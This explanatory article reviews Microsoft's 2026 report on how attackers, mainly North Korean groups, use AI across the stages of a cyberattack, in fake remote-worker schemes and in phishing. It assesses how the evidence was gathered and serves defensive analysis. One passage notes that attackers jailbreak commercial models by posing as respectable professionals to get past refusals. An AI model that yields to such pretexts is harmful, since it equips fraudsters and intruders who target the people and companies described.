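# Microsoft's March 2026 report on attackers' use of AI at every stage of a cyberattack

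## The report and the stages of a cyberattack

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how cyberattackers use artificial intelligence. Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the part of the company that tracks hackers, published it on 6 March 2026 as a long post on Microsoft's security blog, with the subtitle "How threat actors operationalize AI". A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks, whether for a state or for money, and tradecraft means the actor's working methods. The report opens with cases and lists of techniques and ends with advice to defenders, much of it about setting up Microsoft's own products. On 11 March, Greg Schlomer and Vlad H., two analysts who had worked on the research, discussed it more freely in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *AI as Tradecraft* (2026).

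Most of the report concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, code, images or sound in response to instructions. The most important kind here is the large language model (LLM), which responds to written instructions with text and code. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it plan steps, act, check the results and continue without a prompt for each step. For example, an attacker can ask a chatbot to write a deceptive email and then send it themselves, or have an agent send and rewrite such emails unattended until one works.

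Most of the malicious AI use that Microsoft's analysts have seen involves producing text, code or media with language models. Attackers use the models to draft deceptive messages, translate, summarise stolen data, and write and debug malware. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for these tasks, a military term for anything that lets the same troops achieve more. It reduces technical friction and speeds up the work, while human operators keep control of objectives, targeting and deployment. Microsoft also reports early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use, which it attributes to the agents' unreliability and the operational risk.

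The post makes the extent of human control seem more settled than it is. The podcast's host, Sherrod DeGrippo, asked whether the analysts were seeing malware written entirely by AI in real attacks, not just in research. Vlad H. answered, "One hundred percent." In the post, Microsoft says that the operator still controls authoring from beginning to end. Both can be true if a person directs the model while it writes every line, but someone who read only the post would be unlikely to guess that the model might be doing this.

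Microsoft remained cautious in its 2 April follow-up, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), which said that a human was still typically in the loop. Its wording had changed by 1 October, when Cox (2026) introduced the company's annual survey of threats in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. In that survey, Microsoft (2026) describes agentic systems as beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle, the sequence of stages from research on a victim to theft, extortion or damage.

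In the March report, Microsoft also promises to distinguish AI as an accelerator from AI as a weapon, but never defines either term. AI is presumably an accelerator when it helps people do faster what they would have done anyway, and a weapon when the model or its output does the attacking. Microsoft comes closest to a definition in a passage on everyday office tasks, where AI makes an operation more efficient without directly executing an attack. But under a heading that contains the word "weaponization", it calls AI a "malware development accelerator", which removes the distinction. It is more useful to sort the cases by whether a person or the model makes the decisions.

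### Sleet, Storm and the other names

Since April 2023, Microsoft has named the groups it tracks after weather. The second word of a name indicates the group's country or motive. Sleet means North Korea, Typhoon China, Blizzard Russia and Sandstorm Iran, while Tempest means the group is financially motivated. The first word distinguishes groups that share a second word but differ in methods, infrastructure or aims. If analysts cannot yet establish the origin of a cluster of activity, they label it Storm with a four-digit number. Once they are confident, they rename it or merge it with a known group.

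One group can have several names. Microsoft's table lists Storm-1877 as Coral Sleet's former name and Storm-0287 as Jasper Sleet's, and the analysts in the podcast still use both names for Coral Sleet. Other security companies also have their own names for these groups. Many call Emerald Sleet Kimsuky, and Sapphire Sleet overlaps with BlueNoroff.

These names refer to patterns of activity and may not correspond closely to any real office or unit. Jasper Sleet, for instance, is Microsoft's name for North Korea's programme of placing remote IT workers in foreign companies. Microsoft's June 2025 post *Jasper Sleet* says only that these workers probably fall under a particular leadership structure.

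### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose a gang of four decides to extort money from a veterinary medicine wholesaler with 200 employees. The gang and the wholesaler are invented, but the uses of AI at each stage come from Microsoft's report. Most of the stage names match those in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The gang starts with reconnaissance, which means researching its target and the tools to use. It reads the wholesaler's website and job advertisements, works out which accounting software the company runs and finds the name of the finance manager. Microsoft lists three uses of AI at this stage: asking models about publicly known software flaws, comparing tools and hosting services, and preparing false personas, including the vocabulary and qualifications of a particular trade.

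In the next stage, resource development, the gang acquires its equipment. It registers a web address that looks almost like a drug manufacturer's and rents servers for command and control, the channels through which attackers direct compromised machines. Microsoft reports that attackers have produced look-alike addresses with a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. One generates addresses and the other tries to tell them from real ones, and the generated addresses improve until they pass as real. Attackers also use language models to configure hidden infrastructure and repair it when it breaks.

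One member of the gang writes the payload, the malicious program that the attack will deliver. AI finds errors in the code, adapts it to new environments or rewrites it in another programming language. Microsoft places malware development after the stage in which attackers establish themselves, though this gang needs its program before it can do so.

Attackers gain initial access by phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or get someone to run malware. The finance manager receives a lure, an email about an overdue invoice that appears to come from the manufacturer, and opens the attachment. For this stage, Microsoft lists the use of AI to write messages in fluent local language, tailor messages to the target's job and recent activity, invent CVs and portraits, disguise voices and faces in video interviews, and clone executives' voices.

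The uses Microsoft lists under persistence and evasion fit the gang less well because they are mostly about keeping a job. They come from the case of Jasper Sleet, whose workers use AI to answer colleagues, translate documents and write the code their employers expect. The gang has no employer to satisfy, and the closest it comes is sending a polite reply, in character, when the finance manager writes back that the invoice looks wrong.

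Everything from here on is post-compromise activity, which Microsoft divides into seven steps.

| Step | What the gang does | Uses of AI that Microsoft lists |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Looks around the finance manager's computer and the network | Summarising logs and settings, picking out valuable systems, explaining unfamiliar software |
| Lateral movement | Gets from that computer to a file server | Analysing which systems trust each other, ranking targets |
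| Persistence | Makes sure it can return after a restart | Researching methods that suit the victim's systems and raise few alerts |
| Privilege escalation | Obtains an administrator's powers | Analysing accounts and permissions, interpreting error messages after failed attempts |
| Collection | Gathers contracts, payroll and customer records | Turning a broad aim into search queries, summarising files and emails |
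| Exfiltration | Copies the best of the material out | Choosing the most valuable part, so that less data has to move |
| Impact | Threatens to publish unless the wholesaler pays | Judging how sensitive the data is, working out a ransom, writing to the victim, running chatbots that handle the replies |

In nearly every row of the table, AI advises and people carry out the work. Microsoft says that AI speeds up decisions and troubleshooting during lateral movement but does not carry out the movement. The last row comes closest to handing over a whole task, and Microsoft's April follow-up adds that AI in some cases automates the ransom negotiation. Still, the gang picked the wholesaler and the day. The table needs some caution because it is the most detailed part of the report's account of an attack but has the least casework behind it. Microsoft does not link any of the seven steps to a named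 group or a described incident.

A commercial model should refuse some of these requests, so attackers try jailbreaking, which means getting around the model's safeguards. They might claim a respectable profession, for example. Many requests don't require jailbreaking. Schlomer pointed out on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the North Korean workers ask for CVs and cover letters, as honest applicants do.

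### How anyone can know that attackers use AI

The finance manager could not tell whether a person or a model had written the invoice email, and an investigator examining it later might not be able to either. Claims about attackers' use of AI therefore depend on what evidence the investigator could see.

Microsoft usually observes attacks through its own products, which send back telemetry, or security data from customers' systems. Microsoft counts more than 165 trillion signals and 5.2 billion screened emails a day. Analysts can use this data to establish that an attack took place, where it came from and what the attacker did next. To find North Korean workers, Microsoft uses machine learning to pick out suspect accounts from signals such as "impossible travel", where one person signs in from a Western country and from China or Russia without enough time to travel between them. Analysts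 then check the accounts.

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes an August 2025 phishing campaign that the company blocked because of the odd way the emails were addressed, the type of file attached and the website behind it. Such signals stay much the same whether a person or a model wrote the payload. That is reassuring for defenders, but a filter that works equally well in both cases doesn't show how many attacks involved AI. Because Microsoft blocked the campaign, it saw only the first page to which the campaign led and had to infer the fake sign-in page that very likely came next.

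Files that attackers leave exposed, or that police seize, give far more direct evidence of AI use. In October 2024 Microsoft found a public online repository with photographs of suspected North Korean workers, some real and some enhanced with AI. It also held CVs, account details, playbooks for identity theft, and sheets recording work done and payments received. A find like that leaves little doubt that AI was used. But such finds depend on luck, and each shows only the activity of whoever kept the files. Schlomer puts the number of Jasper Sleet's operators in the thousands and says that tools and tactics differ from one cell to the next, so a single repository cannot represent the whole programme.

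Analysts can also look for signs in the code that a language model wrote it. In a Coral Sleet payload, Microsoft found green ticks and red crosses used as status markers, along with chatty comments like those in a chatbot's explanations. For the August 2025 campaign, Microsoft ran the suspicious file through its own AI tool, Security Copilot, which flagged the code as likely produced by a language model. The tool listed five clues, including long-winded names, unnecessary structure and generic comments.

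This is the weakest evidence. It is one model's classification of another's style, with no log or confession to check it against, and many honest programmers now write code with the same habits. Even a correct classification shows only that AI was used to write some of the file, not how much work it saved the attacker or whether the attacker could have managed without it. These clues may also stop being reliable. Vlad H. recalled a colleague who could identify a payload's author from the arrangement of its opening lines, but expects that skill to become useless because a small change to the prompt makes a model write quite differently.

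Only the companies that run AI services can see what attackers ask for. Analysts working on Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) collected activity from infrastructure they had already tied to known groups and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its own platform. Microsoft credits only one example in the March 2026 report to work with OpenAI, Emerald Sleet's questions about a known flaw in a Windows support tool, and that example had already appeared in the 2024 post.

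A provider's records contain the request but usually not the attack, which is the reverse of the gap in telemetry. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) includes evidence that connects the two, an email address that someone had used to open a ChatGPT account and that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such evidence is not always available, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* promises to identify the people behind an account only "where the evidence allows". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers seldom keep to one platform and do not always keep to one model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open-source models to avoid monitoring.

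In the March report, Microsoft seldom makes clear which of these kinds of evidence supports a claim. It usually writes that Microsoft Threat Intelligence "has observed" something. Some of the sample prompts are plainly illustrations, since the analysts introduce them as things attackers "could" or "might" type.

### Examples without a count

Microsoft does not estimate what share of attacks involves AI, and it warns that its examples "don't encompass every observed technique" or every group. Its closest figure is the "thousands of accounts" linked to fraudulent IT workers that it has disrupted, but that figure measures the fraud, regardless of AI's role in it. An AI provider can be more exact about its own customers. Anthropic based an analysis on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. However, that figure covers only one company's banned accounts,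 and nobody knows the total number of attacks to compare it with.

The March 2026 report also names only four threat actors, all of them North Korean: Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet and Emerald Sleet. Microsoft said in 2024 that it tracked more than 300. Schlomer mentioned on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he and Vlad H. both specialise in North Korea, which probably explains much of this selection. The report is therefore poor evidence that North Korean hackers use AI more than Russian or Chinese hackers do, or that they use it in all the ways the report lists. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* nevertheless credited them with the post-compromise uses that Microsoft attributes only to "threat actors" in general.

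## North Korean workers hired under false identities

Microsoft describes Jasper Sleet's use of AI more fully than any other group's. Its members apply for remote technical jobs under false names. Employers who hire them give them a laptop, an account and a salary, so the group seldom has to break in. Microsoft has tracked the operation since at least early 2020, and has also tracked other groups, including Coral Sleet, that seek jobs by similar means. Most of the workers live in North Korea, China or Russia. They are often good at the work, and some companies that unknowingly employed them counted them among their most talented staff.

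The main purpose is to earn wages. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85–90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October. Some workers also steal source code or trade secrets, or threaten to publish the company's data unless it pays. Most are ordered to record their screens as a log of the day's work, so even workers who don't plan theft or extortion usually take data out of the company.

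### From the job advertisement to the daily emails

Suppose the invented veterinary wholesaler advertises for a remote developer to maintain its ordering website. A North Korean worker who wants the job can use AI at nearly every step.

Microsoft has seen Jasper Sleet use generative AI tools to extract the required skills from job postings and tailor false identities to match. Members of the group have also asked AI for lists of names that suit a given culture and for email address formats to go with them. Microsoft gives the example of a request for 100 Greek names.

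Then the worker needs a CV, a cover letter and a portfolio of earlier work. Microsoft noticed that these documents became more polished over time and no longer had the old grammatical errors. The workers also set up profiles on LinkedIn and on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to make the applicant look established. One GitHub user, "codegod2222", was supposedly an engineer with 13 years' experience.

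The workers use Faceswap, an AI application that puts one person's face into another image, to insert their own faces into stolen identity documents and make polished portraits for their CVs. Microsoft worked this out largely from the online repository it found in October 2024. The workers also reuse portraits. The same man appears outdoors in one picture and in an office building in another, and versions of one photo appear on CVs with different names.

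In the interview, voice-changing software hides the worker's accent. Once hired, the worker relies on AI to write everyday messages and code, and to keep each identity's tone consistent across email, chat and documents. This matters for someone who holds several jobs under several names, because a colleague might notice if an identity's tone suddenly changed.

Microsoft adds that AI lets the workers meet expectations in fields they don't know. Fortune reports that North Koreans have posed as heating and ventilation specialists, engineers and architects, and used AI to help produce blueprints and municipal approvals. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical*, from September 2026, says the security company Huntress has also found applications spreading into healthcare, sales and marketing. These cases are better evidence than the programming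 jobs of whether AI can make up for missing skills, because a trained programmer could probably write code without AI but would struggle to draw up plans for a building. However, nobody has published an assessment of how good the blueprints were.

### Voices and faces on video

In June 2025, Microsoft had not itself seen attackers combine AI voice and video. It warned that if this worked, North Koreans could do their own interviews instead of having helpers stand in for them. By March 2026, Microsoft reported seeing real-time voice changing and deepfake video overlays, which put a synthetic face over a live one, used to hide accent, gender or nationality.

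The March list covers threat actors in general, so it does not show that the warning had come true within nine months. In the paragraph that follows, about Jasper Sleet, Microsoft mentions altered photos and voice-changing software but not video.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that at least some workers have gone further. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the investigations company Nisos had infiltrated a cell that relied on AI in its interviews. On 31 July several governments issued a joint warning, the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which lists video that looks manipulated or artificially generated among the signs of a false applicant.

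Yet in October the FBI wrote that the workers were paying Americans for a growing range of services, including appearing on camera. The workers would have less reason to pay for this if they could rely on deepfakes. Some cells probably use deepfakes, while others don't trust them yet.

### What AI has not replaced

The wholesaler's new developer needs a right to work, a bank account and an address where the company can send a laptop. A language model can't supply any of these, so the workers use a real person's name, national identification number and date of birth. They steal these details or rent them from people who know roughly what they are renting out.

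The workers also need a helper in the country of the job, whom investigators call a facilitator. Microsoft found Jasper Sleet advertising for helpers by promising "A Simple, Secure Way to Land a Tech Job". The helper opens a bank account for the worker or lends one, buys SIM cards, and gets the false identity through an online background check. The company ships the work laptop to the helper's home, where the helper signs in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Some workers instead use a small device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. Investigators call a place that houses these laptops a laptop farm. To the employer, the worker seems to be in an ordinary house in the right country.

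The workers have come to depend more on collaborators outside North Korea. The FBI describes Americans who take drug tests for the workers, submit fingerprints for them, or let them use LinkedIn accounts with years of genuine history. Some workers have discussed where best to find Americans under financial stress. The scheme also now uses more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that one raid does less damage. Heiner, a member of the research group SEAL Intel, suggests that the scheme now has recruiters, separate from the workers, who look for these collaborators.

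This complicates a claim that Schlomer made on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He said that the time it took to build believable personas had been one of the limits on the scheme, and that AI had removed it, so the only limit left was how many hours a day a worker could spend applying.

In the FBI's account, by contrast, the North Koreans pay freelancers from South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand to as many openings as possible and to attend interviews. Some of the North Koreans also pass on the job itself for a fraction of the salary, usually to someone in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country. The FBI says they use paid helpers because this makes the workers harder to detect, reduces the effect of police action and lets each team hold more jobs at once.

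Schlomer may well be right about personas. If a worker can invent a hundred applicants in an afternoon, people who can show up become the scarce resource, and spending on helpers ought to rise. The freelancers who fill in applications by hand are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI has taken most of the labour out of applying.

### Wages, prosecutions and sanctions

The scheme was large before generative AI was widely available. Microsoft cites a US government finding that over 300 American companies, including several in the Fortune 500, unknowingly employed these workers between 2020 and 2022. The workers also tried to gain access to information at two government agencies. ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, so chatbots can have had little to do with most of those jobs. AI's effect since then is hard to measure because the published figures don't include a separate count of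 jobs that workers won with its help.

By June 2025 Microsoft had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that the workers had created. The same month, the Justice Department announced that authorities had seized about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts in actions across 16 states. That November the department announced five guilty pleas, including one from a Ukrainian who had dealt in identities.

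Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans who ran laptop farms, received longer prison sentences in 2026, of 108 and 92 months, HR Dive reported in April. Their scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 people, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, after agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas. An FBI official said each laptop may represent one company that hired a North Korean (North Texas e-News, *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network used to penetrate*, 2026).

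As the indictment describes it, much of the scheme consists of looking after hardware and moving money. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an Ohio resident whom prosecutors name as a co-conspirator but have not charged. He allegedly kept some two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts under false names. It is unclear whether this group was connected to the Texas homes. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department did not answer that question.

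Three of the cases include enough figures for a rough comparison.

| Case | Companies | Earnings | Rough average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 indictment of two North Koreans and three helpers | Ten of at least 64 | At least $866,255 | $87,000 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | $50,000 |
| October 2026 indictment | More than 70 | About $3 million | $43,000 |

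The amounts in these three cases total about $9 million over several years. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Treasury estimates that such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. The three cases are only part of the court record, but their total is little more than 1% of that one-year estimate. Either prosecutors have reached only a small part of the scheme or the estimate is much too high, and the court cases aren't enough to show which.

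On 28 October 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation, a North Korean company called the First Financial and Technical Development Center (Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). The Treasury says the company helped workers use AI in their attempts to get jobs at American companies. The company also allegedly managed millions of dollars that workers in Russia had earned (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Australia and the European Union imposed North Korea-related sanctions the same month (The Korea Times, 2026, *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*).

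The Treasury's allegation supports Microsoft's general account from outside the company. Schlomer said Jasper Sleet took up AI so early because its scattered cells were free to experiment. The allegation suggests that at least some of them also had help from their superiors.

### Requests that look like anyone else's

An AI company can train a model to refuse requests for malware, but the requests for CVs and cover letters that Schlomer described on the podcast contain no obvious reason for refusal. They are dishonest because of who sends them and how the sender uses the answers, and the prompt may not show either. A rule strict enough to block the North Korean workers would also block honest applicants who want help with a cover letter in a second language.

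I have no good reply to this argument when it is applied to single requests for text, but it doesn't cover everything on Microsoft's list. Putting a new face into someone else's passport is an unusual request, and a company that runs an image service could reasonably refuse it. However, Faceswap, a free, open-source program, runs on the user's own computer, so if the workers use it, no company can refuse the request.

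The argument is also weaker when a provider looks at a whole account. One CV is unremarkable, but it would be very odd for a single job-seeker to request forty CVs under forty names, all with much the same career, and then replies to managers at three different companies. An AI company that keeps usage records can look for that pattern without deciding whether any one of the CVs was acceptable to write.

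Other online services can already work this way. In the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, the governments advise freelance platforms to watch for several accounts that share an identity document or an internet address, for a payment account in a different name, and for unnaturally long working hours. Good prose doesn't hide these signs. The governments also tell employers to look for unnatural phrasing, but add that a language model may have removed it.

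Microsoft has tried the same approach on job applications. On 21 April, Microsoft (2026) described how Jasper Sleet uses hiring portals, with Workday, a widely used personnel system, as the example. The group's members use a company's careers site to browse vacancies, submit applications and fill in questionnaires. Honest applicants leave the same entries in the system's logs, but Microsoft saw multiple outside accounts repeat these steps in a consistent pattern, from internet infrastructure it had already linked to the group.

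Once hired, the new employee signs in to Workday and enters payroll details from that same infrastructure. Microsoft has seen a spike in "impossible travel" alerts during these employees' first months on the job. Agarwal and Jamodkar wrote on Microsoft's community site in January 2026 that one detection effort had led to more than 200 notifications and protected over 40 organisations.

All this depends on having an initial lead. Microsoft could pick out the Workday accounts because it already knew some of the group's addresses. Without them, the accounts would have looked like those of busy applicants. An AI company could also mistake innocent users for these workers, since a careers adviser or a CV-writing service also handles dozens of names from one account. The FBI warns that aggressive controls against these workers carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and shutting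 out qualified applicants.

The workers can also adapt by using a separate AI account for each false name, which would remove the most obvious pattern. Because thousands of operators work in separate cells, no single account would need to show much activity. The FBI says that the workers already go through bank accounts, social media accounts and street addresses at an unusually high rate because of bans and other disruptions. A ban therefore slows the workers down and costs them money, but doesn't stop them.

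The workers are sometimes careless. The security company CrowdStrike found that since May 2026 they had been disguising video equipment as an ordinary webcam and reusing the same disguised device in several jobs, as Otto reported. A single employer would see only a webcam, but someone who could compare several employers' records might see the same webcam used by people who supposedly had never met.

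AI companies could also check their accounts against a list of Jasper Sleet's known infrastructure, like the information Microsoft shared with OpenAI in 2024. They could then find some of the workers' accounts even if nothing in the workers' cover letters looked suspicious.

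## Researching targets and writing phishing messages

While Jasper Sleet's workers seek wages, Emerald Sleet, another North Korean group, seeks to learn what foreign experts and officials think about North Korea. Schlomer said on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the group has used much the same methods for nearly a decade. Its members write to policy specialists while posing as staff of a reputable university or non-governmental organisation. Some of their messages deliver malware, but more recently the group has often just asked questions. If a think-tank analyst replies with their views on nuclear policy, the group gets the information it wants, and the exchange contains no malicious link or attachment for a filter to catch.

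Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to one person or organisation. It takes research and careful writing, and language models can help with both.

### What Emerald Sleet asked

In February 2024, Microsoft described four uses of language models that it and OpenAI had linked to Emerald Sleet. The group asked models to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear programme. It generated text that Microsoft thought was probably meant for spear-phishing emails to such people. It also asked for help with simple scripts and web technologies, and for information about published software flaws. Microsoft reported that all the accounts associated with the group had since lost access.

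The drafted text was probably more useful to the group than the list of experts. Think tanks publish staff pages, so the group could have found much the same names with a search engine in an afternoon. It is harder to pose convincingly as a research fellow in a foreign language over several replies. Microsoft did not report whether any of the drafted text reached a target.

One of the published flaws was CVE-2022-30190, nicknamed Follina, which affects a Windows support tool. Microsoft reused it in March 2026 as its only named example of attackers researching vulnerabilities with AI. The flaw was nearly four years old by then, so it is a poor guide to what attackers were doing in 2026.

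### Known flaws and new ones

An attacker who asks a model to explain Follina is studying a flaw that someone else discovered, and can use it only against computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. Finding an unreported flaw is much harder, but the flaw is also much more valuable because no fix exists yet. Weaponisation, an intermediate task, means turning a description of a flaw into an attack that works reliably. People call all three "vulnerability research", so the phrase alone gives little idea of how worried to be.

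On the podcast, DeGrippo asked whether North Korean groups were using AI for vulnerability research, and mentioned Citrine Sleet, which had chained two exploits for Chromium, the code underlying several web browsers. Schlomer answered, "I don't know that we've seen that specifically." Taken literally, his answer conflicts with Microsoft's Emerald Sleet example, so he presumably meant discovering new flaws.

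Schlomer said groups like Citrine Sleet are more bureaucratic, so they can't take up new tools as freely as Jasper Sleet's scattered cells. That may be true of Citrine Sleet, but Emerald Sleet, which also gathers intelligence, was trying out language models by early 2024.

Microsoft gives even less detail about attackers' research into tools. Attackers ask models to recommend remote-access programs, software that disguises code, and cloud services suitable for command and control. They also ask how to get past the security software on a victim's computers. Microsoft doesn't link these requests to a particular group. Such advice could help a beginner avoid a bad choice, but an experienced attacker probably has favourite tools already.

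By the autumn of 2026, Microsoft was making much stronger claims about software flaws. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company's annual survey described attackers using AI models to find flaws in source code, compiled programs and the systems that run AI models. In a summary for security chiefs published on 3 November, Microsoft (2026) said that finding and weaponising a flaw now often takes only a well-written prompt, and gave a median time of less than 24 hours between a flaw's discovery "in the wild" and its weaponisation. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added more than 110 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, most of them within a week of disclosure.

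Part of this speed comes from the patches themselves, because an attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to test them, therefore calls a patch a disclosure. AI makes the comparison faster and more reliable. The flaws found this way are already known. Known flaws also gave attackers entry in the AI-run intrusions that Microsoft saw in 2026, which consistently began with vulnerable software exposed to the internet.

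The number of newly published flaws doesn't show how many of them attackers found first. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counted nearly 40,000 CVEs in the first half of 2026, and the November summary projects a record for the year. The record may well reflect AI's growing ability to find flaws. But defenders and independent researchers also use AI to look for flaws, and unlike attackers, they have a reason to report what they find.

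### An invisible business chart

Most phishing doesn't require a software flaw, only someone who opens the wrong file. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* describes a criminal phishing campaign that the company detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send a fake notice that someone had shared a document. The attachment's name suggested a six-page PDF, but the file was an SVG, a text-based image format that can contain small programs. Opening it sent the browser to a page with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to confirm that a visitor is human.

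The attackers had disguised the program inside the picture. The file began like a business dashboard, with chart bars and month labels, all fully transparent. Someone who glanced at the code might think it only drew a chart. The file also contained a long, invisible string of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares". A script converted these words into instructions to redirect the browser, record its characteristics and track the session.

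Phishers more often hide code with encryption, so this unusual method made the analysts suspect AI. They gave the file to Security Copilot, which described the code as "not something a human would typically write from scratch". Its clues included the thorough but formulaic disguise and formal declarations that the attack didn't need. It also cited function names that ended in random characters, but these aren't very strong evidence, because ordinary programs for disguising code can produce them too.

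Microsoft's filter caught the campaign by other signs. The attackers had addressed the emails to the sending account and put the real targets in the blind-copy field, and the attachment led to a web domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing. Microsoft had not seen this method of disguising code before, but the disguise still made the file suspicious, so the invisible chart may have made the attack easier to catch.

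The evidence that the attackers may have used AI is in the code. The email was an ordinary file-sharing notice, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI makes phishing more persuasive.

### What AI changes in a lure

Microsoft described a more relevant campaign on 6 April 2026. It abused device codes, which let someone sign in on a television or printer by typing a short code into a browser on another device. The attackers requested the codes themselves and tricked victims into entering them on Microsoft's real sign-in page. The attackers could then access the victims' accounts without stealing their passwords. They used generative AI to write emails that suited each victim's role, with themes such as invoices, requests for proposals and manufacturing workflows.

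Microsoft says this campaign had a higher success rate than traditional device-code attacks, but it attributes the improvement to automation and to the way the attackers generated the codes. Device codes expire after 15 minutes. Earlier attackers put the code in the email, so it had expired if the victim opened the message too late. These attackers generated the code only when the victim clicked, which is clever but fairly ordinary programming. Microsoft did not measure how much the AI-written emails contributed to the success rate.

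Many criminals still don't tailor their messages. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attacks involving business email compromise, fraud in which the criminal usually poses as a colleague or supplier. Most were generic messages that took little effort. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes one such automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Criminals could send email that fast long before language models existed.

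Where criminals use AI, the most obvious change is fluent language. The gang that attacked the veterinary wholesaler might once have had to send a clumsy email or find a translator. Now it can write fluently to the finance manager in English and to a German supplier in German. It can also have a model add details from the web, such as the manager's job title or the company's recent announcement of a new warehouse. The overdue invoice can then be for shelving, which a company opening a warehouse might plausibly have ordered.

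A model can also imitate a particular person's writing. Schlomer described how an attacker might give it a public figure's blog posts and emails and ask for a message in the same style. Someone who already corresponds with that person might not notice anything wrong. Schlomer's example was hypothetical.

These changes undermine the common advice to look for misspellings and odd punctuation. Schlomer thinks those signs have disappeared and asked what people should look for instead. DeGrippo added that an attacker could request a few mistakes to keep the message from looking too perfect, because some errors just look like a person's way of writing. The advice always had a weakness, since it encouraged people to trust well-written emails.

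Two studies from 2026 asked people to judge AI-written messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media data to generate emails and compared readers' reactions to them with reactions to real phishing emails from an archive. Readers found the AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personalised ones tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). But the comparison favoured AI, because its emails were tailored, while criminals had sent most of the real ones to large numbers of people.

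*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) isolates the effect of personalisation better because AI wrote all the messages. Across 1,436 ratings, messages scored an average of 60 out of 100 for convincingness. Those with the most workplace detail scored a modest 7.6 points higher than those with the least (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.1). Participants chose to open the link in 37% of their responses, but they knew they were answering a survey.

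### Experiments that counted clicks

Other researchers have sent phishing emails to real inboxes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

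One group received an adapted spam message, and 12% clicked on its link. A second group received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each participant, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email, and 54% clicked. When a person could intervene in the AI's work, the click rate was 56%.

The human experts had a harder task than the AI, so their equal scores don't establish that AI had caught up with them. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration broad enough to suit everyone, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. With only 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The participants had shared their field of work and were expecting relevant emails, which probably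 made them more likely to click.

Microsoft's April 2026 follow-up presented these figures as if they came from real attacks. Microsoft wrote that it was "seeing" click-through rates of 54% for phishing operations that use AI, against roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. It gave no source for the numbers, and both match the experiment exactly. It also called the difference a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, so the increase is 350%.

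Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) had already included the same two figures, and also reported that filters are equally likely to block the AI-written emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The click rates are the same as in 2024, so they are not new evidence.

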